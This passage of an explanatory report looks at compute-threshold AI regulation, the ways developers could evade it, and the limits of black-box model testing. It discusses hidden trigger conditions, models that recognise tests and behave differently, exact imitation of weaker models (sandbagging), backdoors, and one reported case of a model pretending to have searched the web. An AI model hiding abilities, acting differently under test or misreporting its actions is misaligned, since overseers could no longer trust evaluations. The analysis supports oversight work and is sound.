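N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. To process one token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. Each token therefore takes about 6N operations.

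A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is above the EU's threshold but below California's 10²⁶. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. If the smaller model is a student that learned from the larger one's outputs, it may be much more capable than that number suggests.

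The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second. Assuming training achieved 40% of that, the larger model would need about 25 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips running for a little over two months. The two methods draw on different records, which makes lying harder. A developer that understated the number of tokens would also have to explain what its chips were doing for the rest of the time.

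Small choices in how compute is counted matter near the threshold. The Commission counts every operation equally, so a developer can't lower its total by training with less precise numbers. But it accepts any estimate the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A student model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵. That allowance makes sense before training, when plans can still change. Afterwards the developer has logs, and a regulator could reasonably ask for a tighter figure from any developer that reports a total just under the threshold.

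### Four gaps in the count

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that can make a model more capable without a matching rise in its counted compute. All four are ordinary engineering practices that developers often use simply to save money or improve a product. The US rule the paper examines is Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The government revoked the order in January 2025, but the paper's estimates are relevant to any compute threshold.

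If a rule counts only the original training run, a developer can stop just short of the threshold and then continue training the model, calling it fine-tuning. But counting all fine-tuning would be impractical. It typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, and at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original model's training compute. They derive this figure from a published scaling law, under which 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction error by 2%, about the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from random variation.

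The 15% line is probably too high. The scaling law describes further training on general text, whereas fine-tuning uses examples chosen for a purpose, so each operation can achieve more. Pistillo and Villalobos plot three families of models in which fine-tuning took less than 10% of the training compute, and they conclude that it can have a significant effect, particularly on narrow tasks. They also mention a method that drastically improved performance using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. A model that became much better only at virology could stay far below the line, yet it might worry a safety regulator more than a model that became 2% better in general.

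The second technique is to reuse an existing model, mainly through distillation, in which a student model learns from a finished teacher model and so needs less compute to reach a given ability. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at up to about tenfold, which seems to be the upper end. Several of their examples show only that a student can be much smaller than its teacher, not that it performs as well. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than the model it learned from. When they compare students with ordinary models of equal performance, the best students needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Some results from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, come closer to tenfold. One agent taught by trained agents matched the performance of an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps.

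They suggest two remedies for distillation. A rule could cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, or it could set a threshold ten times lower for distilled models. In the EU the lower threshold would be 10²⁴ FLOP, and the 100-billion-parameter student would be well above it. But a student whose training compute was cut by a factor of only 2.5 would face the same threshold as one whose compute was cut by a factor of ten.

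Model expansion starts with a small trained model, adds untrained parameters and trains the enlarged model, which learns faster than it would from scratch. Published savings in training compute range from about 20% to 76%. At a saving of 50%, a model that would normally need 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But most of the experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, such as BERT and GPT-2, so the savings may not be the same for frontier models.

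Developers can exploit the remaining gap without extra training by using more compute for inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. They can let the model reason for longer, or generate many answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can make up for about 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10²⁶, with no increase in its training compute. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

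Cost limits this technique, since a company with millions of customers can hardly spend 1,000 times more on every reply. But someone trying to break into one valuable target needs far fewer replies and may be willing to pay for them. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, many agents targeted a single company. A rule based only on training compute would apply equally to a model used this way and to the same model answering homework questions.

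### What the current laws count

The European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. Fine-tuning by the original developer counts whenever it happens, because the Commission treats all later development as part of the same model's life. The definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53 similarly counts compute from the original run and from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10²⁶ FLOP.

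| Technique | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the original developer | Counted | Counted |
| Distillation | Generating private training data is counted; training the teacher is not | No specific provision |
| Model expansion | Compute behind the reused weights is counted, with no adjustment for the saving | Counted as a modification, with no adjustment for the saving |
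| Extra inference compute | Not counted | Not counted |

The EU's treatment of distillation is stricter than it first appears. A developer may leave out the compute that trained the teacher. But it must include the compute that the teacher used to write private training data for the student, even for samples that the developer later threw away. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter teacher writes all 15 trillion tokens for the 100-billion-parameter student. Writing needs only the forward calculation, at 2N operations per token, so it takes

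2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Adding the student's own 9 × 10²⁴ brings the total to 2.1 × 10²⁵, more than twice the threshold. If the teacher generated only a twentieth of the text, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁴, and the student would stay below the threshold. The rule therefore catches a student trained entirely on its teacher's text, but it could miss one trained mostly on ordinary text with a smaller, well-chosen portion from the teacher.

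Compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if anyone can access the data, because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. This exemption also seems to cover a developer that publishes the output of its own teacher model. But publishing the output would give competitors the same data, which should discourage most companies from doing it just to lower their compute count.

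Pistillo and Villalobos also consider a teacher that is above the threshold but never goes on the market. Keeping it in-house may not be enough to escape the AI Act, as Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The Act's exclusion for internal models does not cover models that are essential to a product for others, and a teacher built only to produce a commercial student is arguably essential to that product.

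The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of compute. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law, so this clause may not apply when the Act takes effect. New York's threshold, like California's, concerns training and does not count extra inference compute.

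### When another firm modifies the model

The EU has a separate rule for a firm that modifies somebody else's model. The European Commission will normally treat the firm as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The firm then takes on a provider's duties for its modification. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too. A firm that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute should use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For an original model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

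The limit is a proportion because the same data takes more compute to process in a larger model. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third of the original compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to fine-tune it on 5 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit. Under the 15% proposal, the limit would be 2.25 trillion tokens, and successive rounds of fine-tuning would count together. The Commission does not explain how its test applies when several firms each add a little less than a third.

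There is another gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one firm trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an independent firm fine-tunes it with 2.5 × 10²⁴. The final model took 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP to produce, but neither firm would normally have the stricter duties, because the first firm's model never crossed the threshold and the second firm used less than a third of the original compute. The Commission has some room to respond, because the one-third test is only an indication of a significant change in the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. It also counts work done on the original developer's behalf as the developer's own, so a developer could not avoid the duties by hiring a contractor for the last part of the training.

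The European Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission has said it will review them as technology and the market change. In April 2026, its web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* still presented the 2025 guidelines and mentioned no revision.

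### Can a regulator catch a false declaration?

A developer might also report a false number, or none. The Commission could do little about this until August 2026, when its enforcement powers took effect. 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, and that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the developer.

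Documents are more useful if the regulator can compare them with something the developer did not write. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether the readings that AI chips already produce could be used for this comparison. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most developers train on, report their power draw, temperature, memory use and other quantities. A monitor can collect nine such readings every second without slowing the chip or seeing the model's weights or data.

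The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Some were ordinary training or inference, and others were unrelated work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 runs they disguised training, for example by mixing it with inference, limiting its memory use or padding it with idle time. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to decide from the readings whether a GPU was training a model.

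The energy used in training gives a physical reason to expect rules based on training compute to be harder to game. The backward calculation takes twice as many operations as the forward one, so training on a given number of tokens uses about three times as much energy as inference. A developer can train less or spread the energy use over a longer time, but it cannot adjust the weights without doing the extra computation.

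The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, although the paper describes this figure in one place as covering all the runs and in another as a baseline without disguises. The tests against new disguises are more informative. Over five rounds, the researchers invented disguises that exploited the classifier's weaknesses and then retrained it. They also tested it on a family of disguises left out of its training, to see how it would handle a disguise nobody had anticipated. Average accuracy was 95.2% overall and at least 99.6% for disguised training that used several GPUs at once.

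An evader who could study the classifier did much better, with disguises that escaped an earlier version up to 94% of the time. After retraining on similar attacks, the classifier detected between 43% and 87% of new ones. A regulator would therefore have to keep its classifier secret and update it regularly.

These results depend on the readings being genuine. A developer that rents GPUs from a cloud company cannot easily alter them, but one that owns its data centre controls the whole software system and could send the regulator false data. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring would need tamper-resistant readings, signed transmission and protected software. They have shown that genuine readings carry enough information, but they have not solved the hardware security problem.

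The experiments were also small, using machines with at most eight GPUs, while a frontier run uses thousands. Larger runs may be easier to recognise because their chips exchange data in distinctive patterns, but the study did not test this at full scale. False alarms would also matter more at that scale. The classifier mistook other work for training in 3.1% of cases, so about one reading period in 32 would look suspicious in a data centre that only ran inference. A regulator would have to look for patterns that persist across readings.

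Frontier developers pose a further difficulty because they train models openly all the time, so their false declarations would more likely concern how much of that training belonged to a particular model. The Commission lets developers leave out of the count failed data-generation experiments and exploratory research that only taught the staff something, so a dishonest developer could record part of a training run under one of these headings. The classifier would correctly detect training either way. Chip readings could at most give the regulator a reliable total, and it would still need an audit to check how the developer had divided that total among its models.

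### Training spread over many sites

A rule that monitors large data centres gives developers a reason to use many small ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), simulates this strategy. In newer training methods, separate sites each work on a copy of the model and only occasionally exchange compressed updates, so ordinary internet connections can be fast enough. Rahman assumed that the regulator registers every site with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, the strictest limit in any published proposal, and that the developer has about two years.

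Even under these conditions, the simulated developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold. The hardware would cost about $31 million for the EU's threshold, roughly three times the cost of training at a single site, and about $3.8 billion for California's. Rahman concludes that distributed training leaves a growing gap in enforcement and that existing technical countermeasures are not enough on their own.

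The general finding is better supported than the price estimates. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. Rahman estimated the methods' efficiency from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, but the largest scenario has thousands of sites. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good training text, which might not be true at the top of the range.

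A developer that crossed a threshold this way would also get a weaker model for its compute. Small sites have too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient. By Rahman's adjustment, the $3.8 billion run at 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Rahman thinks this adjustment is too harsh for moderate cases, since companies often train small models for longer on purpose to make them cheaper to run, but this scenario isn't a moderate case because it uses 51 times the efficient amount of text for a model of its size.

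A company seems unlikely to split a training run to escape SB 53, since the law's duties are mostly to publish and report, and its penalties are at most $1 million. Splitting a run makes more sense for a developer facing a ban, or for a government. A company also has to show its product to customers. If its model matched rivals that had declared ten times as much compute, a regulator would have good reason to investigate, though the match wouldn't prove evasion because better engineering might explain it.

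Rahman prefers countermeasures that rely on the extra hardware and people a split run needs. A registry of AI chips would show large purchases that no declared project explains. Future chips could also report their location, which existing ones cannot do securely. Rewards for whistleblowers should work well against private companies, because staff would have to install and maintain equipment at hundreds of sites and any of them could report it. Rahman also recommends short-notice inspections and financial investigations, and would require sites to register if they have a lot of memory, as well as if they have a lot of computing power. The memory rule would raise the cost of an undeclared 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half. Rahman rejects limits on internet speed because they would burden everybody, and expects little from monitoring internet traffic because the updates are encrypted and small enough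 to hide among ordinary use.

### A first filter or a fading proxy?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute as a first filter. Regulators would use it to identify models that deserve a closer look, then use other evidence to decide what precautions those models need. Sara Hooker is more critical in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that thresholds ignore abilities that emerge from how people use a model. Ansari accepts thresholds as a useful initial screen but thinks regulators also need rules for inference.

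Falling compute requirements support Hooker's view. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI study, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the slowest of these rates, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, and the AI Act lets the Commission change it without a new law. But each reduction would subject smaller developers to the rules, and Barnett expects compute-based rules to become unworkable if progress continues long enough.

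A fixed threshold also picks up models that are no longer exceptional. About 20 models appeared to be above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, and the number grows as companies spend more. The threshold therefore becomes too low to single out the largest models, and it also misses efficient models trained with less compute.

These objections are about accuracy, and they would apply even if every developer were honest. A critic who objects that thresholds can be gamed has to show that developers behave differently because of them. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, makes this objection when she warns that thresholds encourage developers to get below them without making their models less dangerous.

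In everyday use, most of the four accounting gaps are problems of accuracy rather than gaming. Companies distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and they let models reason for longer because customers want better answers. If the result is a capable model below the threshold, the regulator needs a better threshold or a second criterion. A developer is gaming the rule if it divides up a training run in its records or hides a teacher model to keep a student model's compute count low. Counting rules, audits and penalties can help address such gaming. Motive is hard to prove from outside, but unnecessary expense is a clue, because a developer has no ordinary business reason to pay three times as much to train in small, unregistered sites when a data centre is available.

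Training compute is harder to game than test scores. To misreport it at frontier scale, a developer would have to hide or misattribute the work of thousands of chips, and many people hold records of the power, purchases and staff involved. Hooker's objection is stronger, but it applies mainly to laws that use compute alone to decide which models they cover. SB 53 comes close to doing this, because it has no procedure for covering a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Act allows the Commission to designate such a model.

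A developer that asks for an exception for a model above the compute threshold has to prove that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. But the Commission expects benchmark results as part of the evidence, so the developer still has an incentive to make the model score badly.

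## What can a tester learn by questioning a model?

The amount of compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. To find out more, a tester usually sends the model questions and reads the answers. Some limits of this black-box testing follow from arithmetic and apply even when the tester makes no mistakes.

### The number of questions needed

Suppose a model misbehaves only under some hidden condition, such as a particular phrase in the question, and a share ε of the test questions meet that condition. The tester doesn't know what it is and draws questions independently at random. Each question misses the condition with probability 1 − ε, so the probability that all m questions miss it is

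(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

To see the condition at least once with probability 1 − η, the tester needs this to be no larger than η. It is enough to ask

m = ln(1/η) / ε

questions. For η = 5%, ln(1/η) is about 3. A condition that one question in 10,000 meets therefore takes about 30,000 questions to find, and one in a million takes about 3 million. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires about half as many questions again.

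A tester who has asked m questions and seen no failures can be 95% confident only that the failure rate on such questions is below about 3/m. A model that passes all 300 questions in a test could therefore still have a failure rate of almost 1 in 100.

Testers can do much better when nobody has hidden the failure. Safety fine-tuning often makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) used the changes that this fine-tuning made to token probabilities to make failures more frequent. They then measured the failures and extrapolated back to the normal model. With up to about 1,000 labelled answers and a scan that needed no labels and little compute, they estimated failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000 in versions of a small open model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor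 of three of the directly measured rates.

Other methods extrapolate from the questions in a test to questions nobody has asked. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of reworded harmful requests to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) made forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many questions as the test contained, but did not study what happens when users ask different kinds of questions than testers do.

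These methods depend on rare failures being related to more common ones that a tester can measure. A developer who hides a condition on purpose has a strong reason to avoid those related failures. The method of Reichherzer and colleagues also needs token probabilities from before and after the fine-tuning, which only the developer can supply for a closed model.

### Conditions that are rare in tests and common in use

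Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model with an internal switch that some questions turn on. The tester wants to estimate the average harm per answer in ordinary use, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four quantities matter:

- m is the number of test questions, drawn at random.
- ε is the largest share of test questions that turn the switch on.
- δ is the smallest share of questions in ordinary use that turn it on.
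- L is the difference in average harm between answers with the switch on and answers with it off.

Srivastava compares this model with a safe one that gives the same answers whenever the switch is off. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, no test question turns the switch on, and the tester sees the same answers from either model. The tester must then give both models the same estimate, although their true levels of harm differ by at least δL, so the two errors average at least δL/2. Srivastava's proof gives a bound that is looser by a factor of two, which is why the formula has a 4.

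As an invented example, suppose that one test question in 10,000 turns the switch on, that 20% of questions in ordinary use do, and that every answer with the switch on is harmful (L = 1). The two models' true rates of harm are then 0% and 20%. After 1,000 test questions, the tester should expect to be wrong about one of the models by at least roughly 4.5 percentage points. After 30,000, this bound falls to about 0.25 points. If no test question ever turns the switch on, the bound stays at 5 points however long the test continues. Volkswagen's software was close to this case, since it kept the clean settings on throughout any official test it recognised.

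A tester might hope to do better by choosing each question in light of the earlier answers. To rule this out, Srivastava scatters the condition at random over all possible questions. A mathematical function gives each question a number between 0 and 1, and the switch turns on if the number is below ε. Earlier answers then offer no clue about where to look, and each new question has the same small chance of success. The bound for this tester is

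(εL/4)(1 − mε).

In the example, this comes to about 0.00002 after 1,000 questions. That is about 2,000 times smaller than the bound for random questions because the formula no longer includes δ.

It disappears because of a lemma that is more useful to a regulator than either bound. If the condition is scattered at random, it covers the same share of any collection of questions on average, so it could be rare in tests and common in use only by luck. If it covers one question in 10,000 on average, the probability that it covers at least 20% of ordinary use is at most 1 in 2,000.

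A large gap between tests and use therefore requires a condition linked to some difference between them. Srivastava concludes that this takes privileged information about deployment, but one of the paper's examples requires none. A self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather may go to a customer who lives where it snows. Snow is then a difference between testing and use that nobody planned. A developer who wants such a gap has to find a cue that also distinguishes the two, such as the exam-like format of test questions, and the tester can try to remove that cue.

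Srivastava also proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can have a hidden condition that no tester with realistic computing power could find just by questioning it.

### Drawing the test from real usage

The simplest way to remove the cues is to draw test questions at random from ordinary use. Then ε equals δ, and a condition that affects 20% of use will probably show up within 15 questions. A long test can still miss a condition, but only if the condition is also rare in use.

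In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. This lets a developer estimate before a release how often the model will misbehave, and later compare the estimate with what happened.

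They also measured how easily a model can recognise a test. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. They classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. A switch that turned on when this detector classified a conversation as real use would be on in at most 1.1% of those tests and in almost 95% of ordinary use. A live switch would have less information than the detector, which was given the model's replies as well as the questions. Even so, the gap that Srivastava assumes is clearly achievable for traditional tests. For the simulated conversations, three measures of test awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real use.

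The forecasts had mixed results. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, its estimates were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched, where the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. An accidental mismatch therefore seems to have made the simulation underestimate this behaviour by about 95%, even though the researchers were trying to find it. A regulator would struggle to tell such an accidental mismatch from a deliberate one.

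Sampling from real use can still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the sample-size formula, finding it with 95% confidence would take about 30 million. Old conversations also can't include everything that will come up after release. A developer could make a model's behavior depend on a later date or a new tool, and the sample would miss it.

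Outsiders have a more basic difficulty, because the developer has the conversation data. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough to identify some common problems without the developer's data, but the chats are old, and a developer can study a public collection as easily as a tester can.

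### Models that can memorise an audit

A developer can also answer every question truthfully and change the model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies this in fairness audits. A platform uses a model to make yes-or-no decisions about people, and an auditor asks for its decisions on some of them to estimate how much the rate of "yes" differs between two groups. The platform may later switch to another model, but the new one must give the same answers about those people, because the auditor could ask again.

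Suppose the platform's type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. After the audit, the true difference between the groups could still lie anywhere in a range of width

2 − (a + b),

where a and b are the shares of the two groups that the auditor asked about. Before the audit the width is 2, because the difference can be anything from −100 to +100 percentage points. Asking about a tenth of each group reduces it only to 1.8. Only the number of people from each group matters, so no strategy for choosing them can beat random sampling. Godinot and colleagues extend this conclusion to models that can memorise any set of answers up to a certain size while still predicting well elsewhere, as many large models can.

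To measure how much accuracy a platform would lose by evading an audit, one study compared the most accurate version of each type of model with the version that was hardest to audit. It used four types of model and three datasets, the largest with about 22,000 people. In 10 of the 12 combinations, choosing the hardest version to audit would have reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

Auditors do have some help, because the most accurate versions were mostly easy to audit. An honest platform would usually have chosen one of them, so a regulator could ask why a platform had picked something more flexible. Flexibility would probably be a useless clue with large language models, which can all memorise a great deal. The experiments also used small tables of data and no language models, so the 1% figure may not apply to language models. The underlying problem still applies, because a flexible model's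 answers to some questions put little constraint on its answers to the rest. A proof that the audited model is still the one in use would prevent the switch.

### When some tests can stand for all

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. The answer depends mainly on whether the claim is about an average or about every case.

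Suppose a company wants to know how well a medical chatbot performs, on average, at each of 100 hospitals. The tester can use one shared pool of questions if the hospitals' patients ask overlapping questions, but has to test each hospital separately if their questions are entirely different. With a shared pool, the tester scores each hospital by giving more weight to answers on questions that are more common there than in the pool. The number of questions needed grows with 1 + V, where V measures how much the pool differs from the hospital least like it. Under Wu and colleagues' formulas, testing 100 hospitals with V = 1 would take about a fiftieth as many questions as testing them separately, ignoring constant factors.

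This guarantee requires no assumption about how the model works inside. It holds even for a model with a hidden switch, as long as the model stays the same and the tester knows how often each kind of question occurs at each hospital. The developer may be the only one who knows those frequencies.

Questioning a model cannot guarantee that it follows a rule every time. For example, there are 2⁶⁴ possible problems, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, in the addition of two 32-bit numbers. One program might add perfectly while another is wrong only on a single unbroken run of about a million problems, starting at a random place. The faulty program needs little more than an added check on whether a problem falls between two values. Even 4.6 trillion questions could not reliably distinguish the two programs, by the argument of Wu and colleagues.

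A million errors among so many problems would hardly matter to an ordinary user, who would almost never encounter one, but someone who knew where the errors were could exploit them. A test can therefore give good evidence about a chatbot's average answer but almost none about whether its developer has left a backdoor.

Certification becomes easy when the tester knows enough about what kind of system is being tested. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, each of which indicates whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the tester knows that the system computes some parity function, 20 random questions will expose a wrong one with probability above 99.9999%. But questioning alone cannot establish that the system belongs to such a restricted class.

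### Lower bounds without upper bounds

If a model completes a task under controlled conditions, the tester knows that it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls this a lower bound on the model's abilities and argues that tests cannot give an upper bound, since a model may fail only because the tester used it badly. On one security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a common type. Nobody had hidden its abilities, but when other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

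Better elicitation may not help when a model is only pretending to be weak. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes both the model and its evaluator by which inputs each can tell apart. A model that makes finer distinctions than the evaluator can ignore the extra ones and answer like a weaker model, much as a chess master can play like a beginner. A model that makes coarser distinctions can't imitate a stronger one, because it must give the same answer to two questions that look identical to it. Mahran proves that an exact imitation of a weaker model can't be detected from behaviour alone. Anyone who concludes from behavioural tests alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model cooperated.

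Mahran's argument depends largely on the imitation being exact. Mahran assumes that the model can work out what the weaker one would say, which is a skill in itself, and real imitations will often have flaws. A more discerning evaluator, or several with different strengths, may notice them. White-box methods, which examine the model's internal activity, offer a different kind of evidence.

This asymmetry matters more under some rules than others. If a hospital may buy only software that finds 95% of tumours, the developer wants a high score, which is hard to get without the ability or advance knowledge of the questions. If a rule is triggered by dangerous abilities, the developer wants a low score, which proves less about what the model can do. Tests of safe behaviour have a similar weakness. One harmful answer is enough to show that a model can give them, but a model that has refused a thousand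 times may still give one.

Barnett and Thiergart allow one partial exception. When the danger is misuse by outsiders, testers need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it can do. If testers with more skill and better access than any attacker fail to find a dangerous ability, that could give some assurance. But this assurance disappears if someone steals the model's weights. It also depends on the developer's honesty, because a developer could set a condition that hides an ability from testers but not from customers, and any attacker with an account could then use that ability.

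*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report led by Casper, Mindermann and Galeev with more than 100 contributors, similarly concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It treats the worst behaviour found in a test as only a lower bound on the worst possible harm.

### How far the theorems reach

These impossibility results are about the worst case. Srivastava constructs models that defeat the tester and acknowledges that typical trained models may not behave this way. The bounds don't account for how many developers cheat, how much money and effort concealment takes, or how many employees know about it, so a regulator can't use the bounds to estimate the chance that a particular company's clean result is false.

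They also leave out ways of finding the truth other than asking more questions of the same kind. Road tests exposed Volkswagen's cheating when more dynamometer runs would not have, and an engineer who had seen the code could have exposed it without any test. A developer who wants customers to have the full product also needs δ to be large. The condition must then be easy to meet in ordinary use, so a tester who can pass as a customer may need only a few questions to find it.

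In another respect, the results overstate what a tester can learn. Srivastava, like Godinot and colleagues, assumes that the answers come from the model under test, but a tester who relies on the developer's servers cannot be sure that they do.

The theorems are most useful for rejecting arguments. For example, even an honest developer that reports no failures on 1,000 public test questions needs further assumptions to show that failures are rare among its customers.

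### Stating the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions and defend them before outside experts. It names three for tests of an existing model. The first is that the developer has considered every important way the model could cause harm. The second is that the test tasks are easier than the dangerous tasks they stand for, so a model that fails the first would also fail the second. The third is that the testers have brought out the model's full ability. A developer that uses today's tests to predict what the next model can do must also assume, among other things, that warning signs will appear well before the danger does.

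Barnett and Thiergart want development of high-risk systems to stop if the experts find the justifications for the assumptions inadequate. This rule would be severe, since they believe that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, especially for AI systems that act on their own. A company could reasonably object that it cannot prove it has thought of every danger. A regulator could instead require companies to declare their assumptions without automatically halting development, and use weak justifications as a reason to demand safeguards or further tests.

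Declaring assumptions doesn't prevent evasion, but it makes evasion riskier because the developer must either reveal a hidden condition or lie about it. Volkswagen lied under the American disclosure rule. For AI, the declared assumptions should cover the developer as well as the tester. The developer would have to state that the tested model is the one customers use and that, to the developer's knowledge, no condition makes the model behave differently in tests.

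A good declaration would also give numbers. For example, a developer might report no failures in 30,000 conversations drawn at random from last month's use, and claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 such conversations would produce one. The declaration would state that this claim assumes next month's users ask similar things, the graders recognise failures, and the model cannot tell the replayed conversations from live ones. An outside expert could check each of these assumptions separately, and a developer that knew one was false would have made a false statement to the regulator.

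## Does it help to hide the test questions from the developer?

A developer that knows which questions a regulator will ask can fix those answers and leave the rest alone. Meta did something close to this in Japan, according to internal documents that Reuters (2025) reviewed. In 2024 Japanese regulators were worried about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. The regulators were judging Meta's progress by searching the Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scam ads there, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of that week. Japan did not impose the verification rule,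 and Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States and Europe.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about this. He said that Meta deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. The deletions probably did protect some users, but the regulators were using their searches as a sample of all the ads on the platforms, and the sample stopped being representative once Meta focused its cleanup on those searches. The documents describe the aim as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

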